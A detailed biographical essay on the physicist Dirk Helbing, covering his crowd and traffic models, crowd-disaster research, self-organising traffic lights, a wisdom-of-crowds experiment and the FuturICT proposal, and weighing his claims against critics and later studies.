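# Dirk Helbing: from the physics of crowds and traffic to warnings about AI and democracy

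## Education and academic posts

Dirk Helbing (born 19 January 1965 in Aalen, Germany) is a physicist and professor of computational social science at ETH Zurich. He made his reputation with mathematical models of pedestrians and road traffic. Outside his field, he is better known for his views on artificial intelligence and democracy. Since 2013 he has warned that companies and states could use mass data collection to steer citizens.

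Helbing's research is closely connected to his warnings about AI. Since the 1990s he has built computer models in which artificial people follow simple rules, and has run experiments on them. In a February 2020 interview with the Wissenschaftskolleg, an institute for advanced study in Berlin, he complained that the data industry can now do the same with copies of real people. He said that it feeds surveillance data to a program until the program behaves like a particular person, tries out messages on that copy, and then uses the ones that worked on the real person. He claimed that such a copy exists of every citizen, but offered no evidence for this in the interview. He does know the method from his own work, however, and his career largely explains how he came to worry about its use.

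### Göttingen

Helbing studied physics and mathematics at the University of Göttingen from 1984. He received a first diploma in physics in 1986 and the full diploma, roughly a master's degree, in 1990, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (World Academy of Art and Science), which covers the years up to 2016. He had meant to go into particle physics and astrophysics. As a student he also became interested in chaos theory and in self-organisation, in which order arises from many local interactions without a central plan. For instance, people walking in both directions down a corridor tend to sort themselves into lanes.

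A woman's death in Göttingen turned Helbing towards the study of society, by his account to the Wissenschaftskolleg. The city's extreme left and extreme right were constantly at odds. When the police intervened, they went mainly after the leftists and used tear gas. A woman fled with the gas in her eyes, ran into a car and died. A huge demonstration followed, then public discussions about what to do. Helbing felt that people were talking past each other. He thought that a scholar should first define the terms, then develop models and draw conclusions from them. He had been about to take up psychology and sociology, but decided to combine physics with the social sciences instead.

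This is a recollection from some thirty years later, and he has explained himself differently elsewhere. *The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (Helbing and Nagel, 2013), a text from his later years in Dresden, notes only in its author biographies that he "soon" became fascinated by interdisciplinary problems. The accounts are compatible, but his diploma thesis was about pedestrians, quite a different subject from a town's quarrel over police violence. He treated streams of walkers like gases or fluids, and the social force model, his best-known model, grew out of that work. He turned to opinions and conflicts later.

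In a speaker biography, GESDA, a Geneva foundation concerned with science and diplomacy, credits Helbing's thesis with having initiated the modelling of pedestrians, crowds and evacuations. Helbing himself made a vaguer claim in 2020, that he had contributed to the birth of socio-physics, the use of methods from statistical physics to describe collective human behaviour. But the field existed before he entered it. Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues (2026), in *Social Physics*, trace its modern form to the 1970s and 1980s, when Ilya Prigogine and Robert Herman published a kinetic theory of traffic, Wolfgang Weidlich analysed the interaction of social groups, and Serge Galam coined the word "sociophysics". They recall that most physicists rejected the whole idea until the late 1990s, so a student who chose the field in 1990 was taking a risk with his career.

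### Stuttgart and the influence of Weidlich

Helbing went to the University of Stuttgart to do his doctorate under Weidlich, who had been full professor of theoretical physics there since 1966. Weidlich and his colleague Hermann Haken had made Stuttgart a centre of laser theory. The laser is a good example of self-organisation in physics. Below a certain energy supply, its atoms emit light independently, and above it they emit light in step. Haken generalised the idea into synergetics, a theory of how large numbers of interacting parts produce collective order, and Weidlich applied it to society as sociodynamics.

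The procedure runs roughly as follows. The modeller picks a few quantities that describe the group as a whole, such as the number of people, m, who support a proposal. Then he makes assumptions about what leads individuals to change sides, and turns these into rates w at which the group passes from one state to another. Because people are unpredictable, the theory does not forecast m itself. It forecasts the probability P(m, t) of finding the group in state m at time t, by means of what physicists call a master equation:

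dP(m, t)/dt = Σ [ w(m′→m) P(m′, t) − w(m→m′) P(m, t) ], summed over all other states m′.

The probability of a state rises with the flow into it and falls with the flow out of it. In a town of 100 voters, the chance of finding exactly 60 supporters rises when a town with 59 gains one or a town with 61 loses one, and falls when a town with 60 gains or loses one. The model becomes more interesting when the rates depend on m because people imitate each other. With weak imitation, the most likely outcome is a roughly even split. Once imitation passes a threshold, the most likely outcomes are a large majority for and a large majority against, and chance decides which occurs. This resembles the threshold of a laser, which is why a physicist might think the same mathematics could cover both.

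The review *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) notes that a master equation is fairly easy to write down but hard to solve, usually requiring numerical methods. The equation also contains far more information than the available data can check, so in practice researchers derive simpler equations from it. The rates must be based on what the review calls "reasonable and realistic social hypotheses", which physics cannot supply. Perhaps for this reason, Weidlich never had much of a following. *Leben und Werk von Wolfgang Weidlich*, a University of Stuttgart study written in his lifetime, describes sociodynamics as a bridge theory between physics and the social sciences that had found few adherents in either.

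Helbing finished his doctorate in 1992 with a thesis that used statistical physics and the theory of complex systems to study how people's decisions and behaviour affect one another. It won him two research prizes. In an early paper, *A Mathematical Model for the Behavior of Individuals in a Social Field*, he thanked Weidlich for discussions and comments on the manuscript, and cited his work alongside Kurt Lewin's *Field Theory in Social Science*, a classic of social psychology. In 1995 he published a monograph, *Quantitative Sociodynamics*. He continued to study Weidlich's question of how collective patterns arise from individual choices, but with different tools. Weidlich's equations describe how many people are in each condition, while much of Helbing's later work follows each person separately.

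In 1996 he completed his habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, with work on traffic modelling, again in theoretical physics at Stuttgart. That year the German Research Foundation gave him a Heisenberg scholarship, which supports researchers who are qualified for a professorship but do not yet have one. He was an assistant professor at Stuttgart in 1997 and then spent much of his time abroad, at the Weizmann Institute and Tel Aviv University in Israel, as a consultant at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and in Budapest at Eötvös University and the Collegium Budapest.

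### Dresden

Helbing received his first full professorship in 2000 at Dresden University of Technology, where he also became managing director of the Institute for Transport and Economics. The chair was apparently in traffic econometrics and statistics, but the source for this, KrimDok's *Helbing, Dirk 1965-*, is a German library record that took the information from Wikipedia. In 2001 he helped to found a division for the physics of socio-economic systems within the German Physical Society. This fits the account of Kertész and colleagues, who report that physicists who studied society gained an official place within physics at the end of the 1990s.

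After his post in transport at Dresden, Helbing's next post was in sociology. *Prof. Dr. Dirk Helbing*, an undated biography on the site of IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, explains the move without mentioning Göttingen. It seems to come from his first years in Zurich. According to the biography, Helbing's team had patented a decentralised way for traffic lights to organise themselves, and he became interested in sociology because companies and societies are complex systems too. This is a believable motive, but the reasoning is only an analogy, since drivers at a junction mostly share the goal of getting across, while citizens often disagree about what their society is for. Much of his later writing about democracy relies on this analogy.

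### Zurich

Helbing took up the chair of "Sociology, in particular of Modeling and Simulation" at ETH Zurich on 1 June 2007, in the department of humanities, social and political sciences. The simulations were mostly agent-based models, in which many simulated individuals, such as drivers, pedestrians or people with opinions, follow simple rules and the researcher observes what they produce together. Such models make it much easier than a master equation does to represent differences between people, but researchers can seldom prove anything about them and have to run them many times.

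In 2008, sixteen years after his doctorate in physics, the German national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, elected Helbing to its section for economics and empirical social sciences, as its *Professor Dr Dirk Helbing* page shows. In the same year he founded a centre at ETH for the study of crises in complex social and economic systems, and in 2011 he co-founded the ETH Risk Center. He spent part of 2010 as a visiting scientist at Harvard and Oxford, and from 2009 to 2012 he belonged to the external faculty of the Santa Fe Institute, a complexity research institute in the US. In 2013 he won an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council for a project called Momentum. According to the ICES Foundation, on whose expert committee he sat, the project aimed to simulate societies using "cognitive agents", artificial people with something like a mind instead of a few fixed rules. FuturICT,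 the proposal to simulate society on a global scale, also dates from these years.

Helbing's chair became a professorship of Computational Social Science between early 2014 and 2016, though the exact date is uncertain. Biographies disagree about the title because many of them are out of date. *Saving Human Lives* (Helbing, Brockmann and colleagues, 2014), a paper on what complexity science can do to prevent deaths, still used the old name in February 2014, as did Delta's *Dies Natalis*, a notice in Delft University of Technology's newspaper about a ceremony that January. By 2016 Helbing was using the new name in his curriculum vitae. The Leopoldina still has the old title on his page, probably because nobody has revised the entry.

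Computational social science is the study of society with simulations, large datasets and online or laboratory experiments. Helbing co-wrote a programme for the field, the *Manifesto of computational social science* (2012), well before his chair took that name. Against a background of financial crises, riots and epidemics, he and his co-authors hoped to understand society quantitatively by using the "unprecedented volumes of data" that technology now produces about everyday behaviour. The field overlaps a great deal with socio-physics, but it is less tied to physics and depends much more on data. Helbing came to resent how little of that data researchers could use. When he started out, he told the Wissenschaftskolleg, data were expensive and slow to collect. Later they existed in enormous quantities, but companies and intelligence agencies held nearly all of them, out of the reach of university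 researchers. He concluded that science was missing chances to help with problems such as the overuse of resources, a view that also suited his professional interests, and that outsiders could not judge what the owners of the data were doing with them.

Official bodies began consulting Helbing on digital issues around 2014, when he joined a Leopoldina committee on digitalisation. In 2015 he joined a Swiss federal expert committee on data processing and data security. The Digital Manifesto, the appeal for which the German public knows him best, appeared the same year.

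### Delft, Vienna and the present

Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), in the Netherlands, gave Helbing an honorary doctorate at its annual foundation ceremony on 10 January 2014. The ceremony's theme that year was safety, and the other recipient was Deborah Hersman, who chaired the American agency that investigates transport accidents. According to the ICES Foundation, two faculties conferred the degree jointly, one for civil engineering and geosciences and the other for technology, policy and management. He seems to have received the degree for his work on crowds, traffic and risk more than for anything he had said about data, though the university gave no reasons in its announcement.

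In June 2015 he became an affiliate professor in TU Delft's faculty of technology, policy and management, alongside his chair in Zurich. At Delft he directed a doctoral programme, *Engineering Social Technologies for a Responsible Digital Future*. The university advertised ten places for candidates from computational social science, data science and engineering, with applications due in November 2015. Helbing supervised the students together with Delft staff.

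The programme started from the view that software, sensors and algorithms are not neutral, because they reflect the intentions, assumptions and mistakes of the people who make them. It also held that companies mostly build what is profitable, and that no one designs for the good of society. The remedy was to treat values such as privacy, safety and democracy as design requirements from the beginning, and to find ways to show that a finished system meets them. Better design may also ease conflicts between values, and TU Delft gave the example of technology that protects privacy without giving up security. The students were to work on projects such as reputation systems, platforms for online deliberation and new ways for citizens to take part in gathering data. Several projects were linked to Nervousnet, Helbing's plan for a network through which people could share their phones' sensor data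 on their own terms. Compared with his earlier posts, the emphasis had shifted from explaining how people behave in groups to building tools for them.

It is unclear when the programme ended. TU Delft's description gives no end date, and GESDA still lists him as its leader. The Complexity Science Hub's undated *Dirk Helbing* page describes his coordination of it in the past tense. By June 2026, Helbing no longer listed Delft among his affiliations, at least in his academic publications.

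Helbing belongs to the external faculty of the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna. External faculty members have their main post elsewhere, and he has never held a chair in Vienna. He spent part of the 2019–20 academic year in Berlin as a fellow of the Wissenschaftskolleg. His project there, according to the Wissenschaftskolleg's *Dirk Helbing* entry, was a book on the digital revolution as "a Fight for the Future of Our Society".

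In 2026, at 61, Helbing remains at ETH Zurich. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), an introduction he co-wrote for a 34-chapter handbook, lists him under both Computational Social Science at ETH and the Complexity Science Hub.

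## Models of pedestrians, traffic and crowd disasters

Helbing made his name with studies of how people and vehicles move, most of them published between 1995 and 2010. They examine patterns that arise through self-organisation. Some of these, such as the lanes pedestrians form in a corridor, help everyone, while others kill people. The studies therefore give mixed evidence on how much central control is needed, the question that later occupied him.

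### The social force model

In 1995 Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, proposed that pedestrians move as if forces were pushing them. They took the idea from the psychologist Kurt Lewin. Nothing actually pushes the walker, who notices a wall or a stranger and speeds up, slows down or turns by his own effort. Apart from a cap on walking speed, the model consists of one equation for each person:

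dv/dt = (v⁰e − v)/τ + Σ f(people) + Σ f(walls) + Σ f(attractions) + fluctuations

The first term is the walker's drive towards his goal. His current velocity is v, his desired speed is v⁰, and e is the direction of his next destination. The relaxation time τ determines how quickly he corrects a deviation. The second term keeps him away from other people, more strongly the closer they are. People outside his field of view count half as much. The third term does the same for walls. The fourth draws him towards friends, shop windows or street performers, and the last adds random variation, such as whether he passes a lamp post on the left or right. Helbing and Molnár left out the last two terms in their simulations.

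For a person who starts from rest with nobody around, only the first term matters, and the solution is v(t) = v⁰(1 − e^(−t/τ)). With the paper's average desired speed of 1.34 m/s and relaxation time of 0.5 seconds, the walker reaches 0.85 m/s after half a second, 1.16 m/s after one second and 1.32 m/s after two. Walls act over a short range. With the paper's values, a wall one metre away accelerates the walker away from it at 0.34 m/s², which the walker would hardly notice. At half a metre, this rises to 4.1 m/s², more than the walker's own acceleration at the start.

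Lanes form even though the equation contains no term for them and no preference for left or right. A person who meets oncoming walkers has to keep stepping aside until he ends up behind someone going his way, who clears the path for him. He then has little reason to move sideways again, and others end up behind him in the same way. In the simulations, the number of lanes grew with the width of the walkway, to about four at ten metres. Two groups passing through a narrow door in opposite directions also took turns, although the model has no rule for politeness. Once one person got through, those behind him could follow easily. Their side of the door then emptied and pushed less, until the other group could get through.

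Planners can make use of such self-organization by choosing where to put doors and obstacles. Helbing and Molnár, in *Self-Organization Phenomena in Pedestrian Crowds*, found that two doors work much better than a single door of double width, because the pedestrians walking in each direction take over one door. In their simulations, a tree in the middle of a crossing encouraged people to walk around it in a circle and raised efficiency by up to 13%.

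Helbing's own papers do not support GESDA's claim that he initiated the modelling of pedestrians. L. F. Henderson compared crowds with gases and fluids in the 1970s, with considerable success in Helbing and Molnár's view. Helbing, Molnár and Schweitzer argue in *Computer Simulations of Pedestrian Dynamics and Trail Formation* that his approach is weak because it treats encounters between people like collisions between molecules, which conserve energy and momentum. Two people who meet in a corridor can both slow down and then speed up again. Helbing and his co-authors also describe a model that P. G. Gipps and B. Marksjö published in 1985 as a "simple forerunner" of the social force model. Helbing's claim to originality is narrower but still substantial. He and Molnár were the first to put social forces into mathematical form, as Chraibi, Seyfried and colleagues (2009) acknowledge in *Quantitative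 Description of Pedestrian Dynamics with a Force-based Model*, and they used them to explain patterns that earlier models had not addressed.

### Escape panic and "faster is slower"

Five years later, Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek added physical contact to the model in *Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic*, a paper in *Nature*. When two simulated people touch, one new force resists the squeezing of their bodies, and another, friction, resists their sliding past each other. The physicists placed 200 simulated people in a room 15 metres square with a single exit one metre wide, and varied the speed everyone tried to reach.

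The room emptied faster as people's desired speed rose to about 1.5 m/s, but raising it further slowed the evacuation. At higher speeds, people arrived at the door together and wedged themselves into an arch across it, much as grains do in a funnel. Each time the arch broke, a group of people got out before another formed. This slowdown became known as the faster-is-slower effect. It appears only if friction between bodies is strong enough, and it weakens as the exit gets wider.

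In a second simulation, 90 people looked for two invisible doors in a smoky room. When they searched alone, they found a door only by accident. When everyone followed their neighbours, the crowd jammed at one exit and neglected the other. More people escaped when the two behaviours were combined, because some discovered the exits and others copied them. Helbing and his co-authors saw a parallel to experiments on problem solving, in which groups usually do better than individuals but masses are bad at finding new solutions.

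Helbing and his co-authors wrote that they could find no suitable data on panics to test the model quantitatively. They set its parameters partly from ordinary flows, such as 0.73 people per second through a metre-wide door at a relaxed pace. The paper's famous findings about what happens when people push were therefore an extrapolation.

Haghani and Ronchi (2023) report in *Revisiting the paper "Simulating dynamical features of escape panic"* that some later experiments confirmed the effect and others contradicted it. In one, participants told to leave forcefully, but without aggression, got out considerably faster than calm and patient ones. Haghani and Ronchi suspect that ordinary pushing may never reach the range where trying to move faster slows people down. This is hard to tell because nobody can measure the forces in a crowd or the "desired speed" of a person stuck in it, so an experimenter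 cannot easily match a slow exit to a setting of the model.

They also object to the word "panic". The *Nature* paper cites an article called "The myth of panic", and a study of a fatal crush at a concert by The Who, for statements that both works contradict. Research on emergencies does not support the idea that people in mortal danger generally turn on one another. Helbing's later review, *Pedestrian, Crowd, and Evacuation Dynamics* (2013), denies that the simulations assume people behave asocially, "although they sometimes do". This is a fair answer about the arches, which result from haste and friction whatever people's motives are, but it does not supply the missing measurements.

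Chraibi and colleagues raise a more general problem. Force models produce realistic-looking lanes and clogging, but an engineer certifying an emergency exit needs correct numbers. At high densities, programmers often had to add extra rules to stop simulated people from overlapping. Chraibi's group built a modified force model that matched measured flows through bottlenecks between 0.8 and 1.2 metres wide, though overlaps could still occur. A model can therefore be calibrated for a well-defined case, but the calibration does not automatically apply to another building. The complaint is common in socio-physics. The review *Statistical physics of social dynamics*, for instance, criticised physicists for paying "very little attention" to stringent tests of their social models.

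Wide exits help no matter who is right, but telling people to hold back could slow an evacuation if the crowd is not pushing very hard.

### Phantom traffic jams

A phantom jam is a traffic jam with no accident, roadworks or junction to cause it. It can start in a line of cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), whose drivers like to stay one second behind the car in front, a gap of 25 metres. One driver suddenly slows to 23 m/s. The driver behind him needs a second and a half to react, and in that time his gap shrinks by 3 metres to 22. At the new speed he wants 23 metres, so he has to drop below 23 m/s for a while to regain the missing metre. The third driver faces a bigger slowdown than the second did and brakes harder still, and if this continues down the line, a driver eventually has to stop.

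If the drivers had kept a two-second gap, the disturbance would have died out, because the second driver would have had 47 metres left and wanted only 46. This is why phantom jams form only in dense traffic.

The jam then moves backwards along the road. *Self-Organized Control of Irregular or Perturbed Network Traffic*, a 2005 chapter by Helbing, Lämmer and Lebacque, assumes that a standing car takes up about 6.7 metres and that the gap between drivers in congested traffic is 1.8 seconds. Each driver can start only after the one ahead has moved off, so the point at which cars begin to move shifts back by 6.7 metres every 1.8 seconds, which is 3.7 m/s, or about 13 km/h. Meanwhile, new cars join at the rear, so the jam can last long after the driver who caused it has left the road.

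The chapter's model covers only how a jam travels, because in it congestion always starts at the end of a road section. Showing how a small disturbance grows requires a model of individual drivers. Kai Nagel and Michael Schreckenberg, among others, had published such models by 1992, so Helbing was one of several contributors. Phantom jams are an awkward case for the question of control, because every driver behaves sensibly and reacts to his neighbour, as the pedestrians do, but the result is a standstill that nobody wants.

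### The crowd disaster near Mecca

On 12 January 2006, pilgrims trampled one another at the entrance to the Jamarat Bridge in Mina, near Mecca, where up to three million people performed a stoning ritual within 24 hours. Cameras on high poles recorded the accident, and Helbing obtained the videos through the Saudi ministry responsible for the site. Helbing, Johansson and Habib Zein Al-Abideen, an official at the ministry, used a program to track individual pilgrims across an area of 20 by 14 metres. They published their findings in 2007 in *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters*.

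The average density rarely exceeded 6 people per square metre, but in places it reached 10. Where it exceeded 6, the flow fell to a third or less. More people then arrived than could leave, and the crowd became denser still. Unlike car traffic, though, it never came to a complete stop. At 11:53 the smooth flow gave way to stop-and-go waves, which lasted for more than twenty minutes. At 12:19 the crowd began to throw people about in all directions, which Helbing and his co-authors called "crowd turbulence". *Crowd turbulence*, a short companion paper (Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen, 2007), reports that it could carry people 12 metres or more. Some of them stumbled, and those behind could not stop because the crowd was moving them too. The accident began at 12:28.

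Density alone does not show when a crowd becomes dangerous. The physicists multiplied it by the variance of people's velocities, a measure of how much their movements differ, and called the result "pressure". In a packed crowd, pressure is low if people shuffle forward evenly and high if they lurch about. It passed a critical level when the turbulence began, about ten minutes before the accident. The stop-and-go waves had given more than half an hour's warning, and anyone could have seen them by playing the video at ten times normal speed.

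The study's findings also conflicted with Helbing's earlier model. The entrance was 44 metres wide, far too wide for people to form an arch across it. Existing simulations failed to reproduce the turbulence because they did not include people pushing harder when short of space. The explanation of phantom jams did not fit either, since pedestrians change speed much faster than cars. Helbing and his co-authors had a theory for the stop-and-go waves, but admitted that they did not yet understand the change to turbulence.

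All this comes from one accident, so the exact thresholds may not hold elsewhere, but the phenomenon probably occurs in other crowds too. The engineer John Fruin had already described shock waves in crowds of about 7 people per square metre. *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures* (2012), an analysis of the Love Parade disaster in Duisburg, Germany, also identifies signs of turbulence in videos of the ramp to the festival area. *From Crowd Dynamics to Crowd Safety* (2008), by Johansson, Helbing and colleagues, analyses more video from the pilgrimage and recommends that operators keep such facilities well below their maximum capacity.

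For the next pilgrimage, the authorities made the streets one-way, gave registered groups a schedule and a route, cleared squatters from the streets, and used surveillance cameras to count pilgrims automatically. They had also enlarged the pillars at which pilgrims throw their stones. More pilgrims came, and the stoning ritual passed safely. Because so much had changed at once, one safe year isn't enough to tell which measures worked. Nearly all of them were planned centrally, with Helbing's support. Someone inside a dense crowd cannot see that the flow is about to break down, and by the time he feels it, it is too late for him to act.

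### Traffic lights that control themselves

The best case for local control comes from Helbing's work with Stefan Lämmer, whose doctoral thesis on traffic lights he supervised in Dresden. Cities usually calculate signal plans in advance for typical situations, such as the morning rush hour. The lights along a main road repeat a common cycle, with delays between them that create a "green wave".

Lämmer and Helbing (2008), in *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks*, see two problems with planning traffic-light schedules in advance. The number of possible schedules grows so quickly with the number of junctions that no known method can find the best one for a large network in time to use it. A plan made in advance also suits average traffic, which never occurs exactly. They prefer a solution that is, say, 95% as good as the optimum but fits the actual traffic.

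Their method borrows from the two groups at the narrow door. Each approach to a junction gets a priority, and the highest priority gets the green light:

π = n / (p + s + g)

Here n is the number of cars that a green phase would serve, including those about to arrive, and g is the green time they need in seconds. The remaining changeover time is s, and p is a penalty for interrupting a road that has green. The priority is roughly the number of cars served per second. Suppose a changeover takes 5 seconds, one car can leave every 2 seconds, and no penalty applies. A main road with 10 cars has priority 10/(5 + 20) = 0.40 and a side street with 3 cars has priority 3/(5 + 6) = 0.27, so the main road goes first. Because n includes approaching cars, a light can turn green just before a group of them arrives, and green waves form without anyone planning them.

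On its own, this rule could leave the side street waiting for a very long time. It can also fail across a network. Lämmer and Helbing show that two junctions which each work well alone can, once connected, hold green for empty roads while queues grow elsewhere without limit. They therefore added a second rule that overrides the first. When the queue on a road reaches a critical length, the road joins a list of urgent cases, which the junction serves in order. The critical length is

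n(crit) = QT (Tmax − z) / (Tmax − T),

where Q is the average number of arrivals per second, z the time between one service and the next, T the interval the operator wants and Tmax the longest he will allow. Take a side street with two cars a minute, and let T be 90 seconds and Tmax 150. After 90 seconds it takes three cars to force a green light, after 120 seconds two are enough, and at 150 seconds the street gets its turn however few have come. In heavy traffic each rule performed poorly alone, and the combination did much better.

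In a 2010 working paper for the Santa Fe Institute, Helbing and Lämmer tested the approach in a simulation of Dresden's city centre. They compared it with a modern adaptive controller, including green waves, that they had optimised in the same simulation. With their approach, travel times were shorter on average and varied less, which matters for buses and trams that run to a timetable. They don't give percentages for these gains in the abstract.

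The locally controlled traffic lights, which Helbing later used as an argument about society, did better than a control centre that works with a simplified plan. A centre with perfect information and unlimited computing time could always do at least as well as local control, since it could copy the local solution. The argument for local control is that no such centre exists. Helbing and colleagues also wrote in 2005 that a control centre is vulnerable, and that decentralised lights cope better with accidents and local failures.

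The step from simulation to street took some time. Thunig, Kühnel and Nagel, who work on transport simulation, considered the 2008 algorithm promising but unusable for real-world scenarios as published. They had to extend it to handle, among other things, several lanes per signal, minimum green times and short periods of overload. In January 2020 the Swiss city of Lucerne tried out a descendant of the method at two neighbouring junctions, for one week, and ran the old lights for another week as a comparison. Stadt Luzern's *Praxistest Selbst-Steuerung* (2020) reports these average waiting times, which come from an evaluation by ETH Zurich:

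| | Kellerstrasse junction, old → new | Werkhofstrasse junction, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 31 → 22 s | 35 → 34 s |
| Buses | 4 → 3 s | 12 → 6 s |
| Cars | 35 → 29 s | 37 → 23 s |

Pedestrian waits of more than 90 seconds fell by 96% at one junction and 85% at the other. The city kept the new system. However, the test covered only two junctions for two weeks, so it gives little evidence of how the system would work across a whole city.

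The Lucerne system also differs from the 2008 rule. Karrer, Bartsch and colleagues (2021) report in *Praxistest in Luzern zeigt* that it calculates about 10,000 possible schedules every second and picks the best one for the next two minutes. Lämmer co-wrote the paper and is a founder of the company behind the system, so he has an interest in its success. Each junction still works without a master plan, but the operator decides how much a pedestrian's wait counts relative to a driver's, and which rules take precedence when they conflict.

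## FuturICT and the first warnings about surveillance

Between 2007 and 2013 Helbing's subject grew from crowds and roads to whole societies. In *A New Kind of Socio-Inspired Technology*, a talk for the online magazine Edge, Helbing (2012) traced this back to a huge flood that hit Dresden while he was working there. His group extended its research on emergencies to floods, other natural disasters and disaster relief. That led him to systemic risk, the danger that a failure in one part of a system spreads until the whole system breaks down. His chair in Zurich led him back to crowds and on to opinions, cooperation and conflict. The financial crisis then convinced him that scientists knew more about elementary particles than about the economy. In March 2008, a few months before Lehman Brothers collapsed, he and two colleagues had written a newspaper article warning that the financial system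 was unstable, but by his account editors found it too complex.

Helbing thought that financial crises resemble phantom traffic jams, because in both the system can become unstable even when every participant behaves sensibly. His favourite example was the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when trading computers reacted to one another and, by his figure, $600 billion vanished within 20 minutes before the markets recovered. The comparison is plausible but loose. Researchers can work out roughly when a small disturbance in traffic starts to grow, whereas Helbing said in the talk only that connections between banks are useful up to a turning point and dangerous beyond it, without estimating where that point lies.

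### How other people's guesses affect a crowd

Helbing hoped that people could tackle such problems by pooling their knowledge. He also helped to design an experiment on how this can go wrong. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, studied the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that the average of many guesses is often closer to the truth than most of the guesses themselves. The effect occurs when people's errors are large but point in different directions, so that they cancel out. With squared errors, this is an exact identity:

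error of the average = average error of the individuals − diversity of the guesses

Suppose the true answer is 10 and two people guess 4 and 14. Their squared errors are 36 and 16, or 26 on average. Each guess is 5 away from their average of 9, so the diversity is 25, and the squared error of the average is only 1. Then they see each other's guesses and move to 8.5 and 9.5. Both guesses are now closer to the truth, but their average is still 9, and the truth lies outside their range.

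To find out whether real people behave like this, Lorenz and Rauhut put 144 ETH students in separate cubicles, in groups of 12. The students answered six questions about Switzerland, such as the length of the border with Italy and the number of murders in 2006, and estimated each answer five times. After each round, they saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's guesses on another two, and nothing about the others' guesses on the remaining two. They earned 1.40 francs for an estimate within 10% of the truth and less or nothing for a worse one, so they gained nothing by agreeing with the others.

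When students could see other guesses, their own converged, but the group did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer also lay closer to the edge of the range of guesses. In a perfectly balanced group, six guesses lie below the truth and six above it. With social influence, the smaller side had about one fewer guess than without it. The students still became more confident than those who had seen no other guesses. Someone who asked such a group for advice would have no good reason to trust it more, even though its members agreed with one another and were fairly confident.

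The result depends partly on which average is used. The ordinary mean beat the students' individual first guesses in only 21.3% of cases, because a few people guessed far too high. For example, the mean guess for Switzerland's population density was 2,644 inhabitants per square kilometre, while the true figure was 184. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to huge numbers, was 132. Across all the questions, it did better than individuals in 77.1% of cases. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged the groups by the geometric mean, but they showed the students the ordinary mean because few people are familiar with the geometric one. Students who saw only the average were reacting to a number that was usually much too high.

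The participants also came from a single university. They could not explain their guesses to one another, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of discussion. The harm was smaller on easier questions. A later model in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) suggests that influence can help or hurt, depending on how diverse and accurate the initial guesses are. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed data on 2,885 people and found that the outcome depends on the combination of the initial guesses and how centralised the influence is.

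### A simulator for society

FuturICT was Helbing's plan for filling the gap in knowledge that the financial crisis had exposed. In 2009 the European Commission launched a competition for two research projects, each to receive a billion euros over ten years. Half the money was to come from the EU and the rest from member states, partner institutions and industry. FuturICT ranked first among 21 proposals in the initial round, according to a press release on the science news service idw. In May 2011 it became one of six finalists, which received €1.5 million each to develop their plans. Steven Bishop, a mathematician at University College London, coordinated the project, and Helbing was its scientific coordinator. They set out the design in the *FuturICT Flagship Proposal Summary* (2012).

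The Planetary Nervous System was to gather data from social media, smartphones, sensors and public infrastructure, and use them to measure the state of the world in real time. Helbing wanted it to measure trust and solidarity as well as physical conditions. He argued that trust had enormous economic value, as its disappearance in the financial crisis had shown, but that nobody protected or insured it because nobody knew what it was worth.

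The Living Earth Simulator was to feed these data into models of society, the economy, technology and the environment, and compare the possible effects of different decisions. The consortium likened it to a wind tunnel, where engineers test an aircraft design before building it. A regulator deciding how much debt banks should carry, for example, could simulate several limits and look for side effects elsewhere.

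The Global Participatory Platform would let anyone use the data and models, add their own and rate other people's. Helbing imagined citizens spending some months in a virtual copy of a planned city district and changing the design before construction began. They could try out financial rules or voting systems in the same way. He did not want the platform to tell people what to do, since the answers would depend on their values. The ratings might have been a problem, though, because users who saw one another's verdicts on a model might have converged on a mistaken verdict, much as the students in Zurich converged without becoming more accurate.

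The name "Living Earth Simulator" led to comparisons with a crystal ball. In Swissinfo's *Big data sociology, a trend for the future?*, Helbing replied that it would produce something more like a weather forecast, with probabilities for a couple of days ahead. He cited a study of violence in Jerusalem as an example of what simulation could do. His team and its partners used the locations of deaths and injuries between 2001 and 2009 to project violence under four political scenarios. Projected violence fell most with a return to the 1967 borders and a strict separation of Jewish and Palestinian areas. The projection is reliable only if people would keep reacting to one another in the same way after so large a change.

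### What outside scientists doubted

In the *Scientific American* article *The Machine That Would Predict the Future*, Weinberger (2011) collected objections from several researchers. Gary King, who directed an institute for quantitative social science at Harvard, thought Helbing was extrapolating from cases that were unusually easy because drivers and pilgrims share a goal. He added that no theory of social behaviour predicts nearly as well as the laws of physics.

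King also warned that combining models quickly becomes unmanageable. If weather and traffic each have ten possible outcomes, the two together have 100, and ten such systems have ten billion. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, concluded that "getting good models from data alone is hopeless" unless researchers settle for simple ones that miss much of what matters. Helbing accepted part of this, saying in his Edge talk that big data was no solution by itself and that scientists had to combine it with theory. But King's complaint was that they did not have a good enough theory.

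Forecasts about people can also change what people do. A public forecast of a bank run could start one. Alessandro Vespignani, who was planning FuturICT's use of data, called this "the big scientific question". Victoria Stodden, a statistician at Columbia University, said that a political leader cannot act on a drastic recommendation from a computer without being able to explain it. Helbing thought that understandable principles would probably emerge, as they had in his work on traffic.

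The objection that FuturICT was too centralised was awkward for Helbing, who advocated local control. Weinberger's article describes it as a central institution under Helbing that would assemble the hardware, collect the data and return results. John Wilbanks of Creative Commons, which promotes the open sharing of knowledge, wanted scientists to publish linked data across the internet and argue over rival models. Weinberger preferred this too, and told Moyer in *What Is the Future of Knowledge in the Internet Age?* that he put his hopes in "the clash of multiple models".

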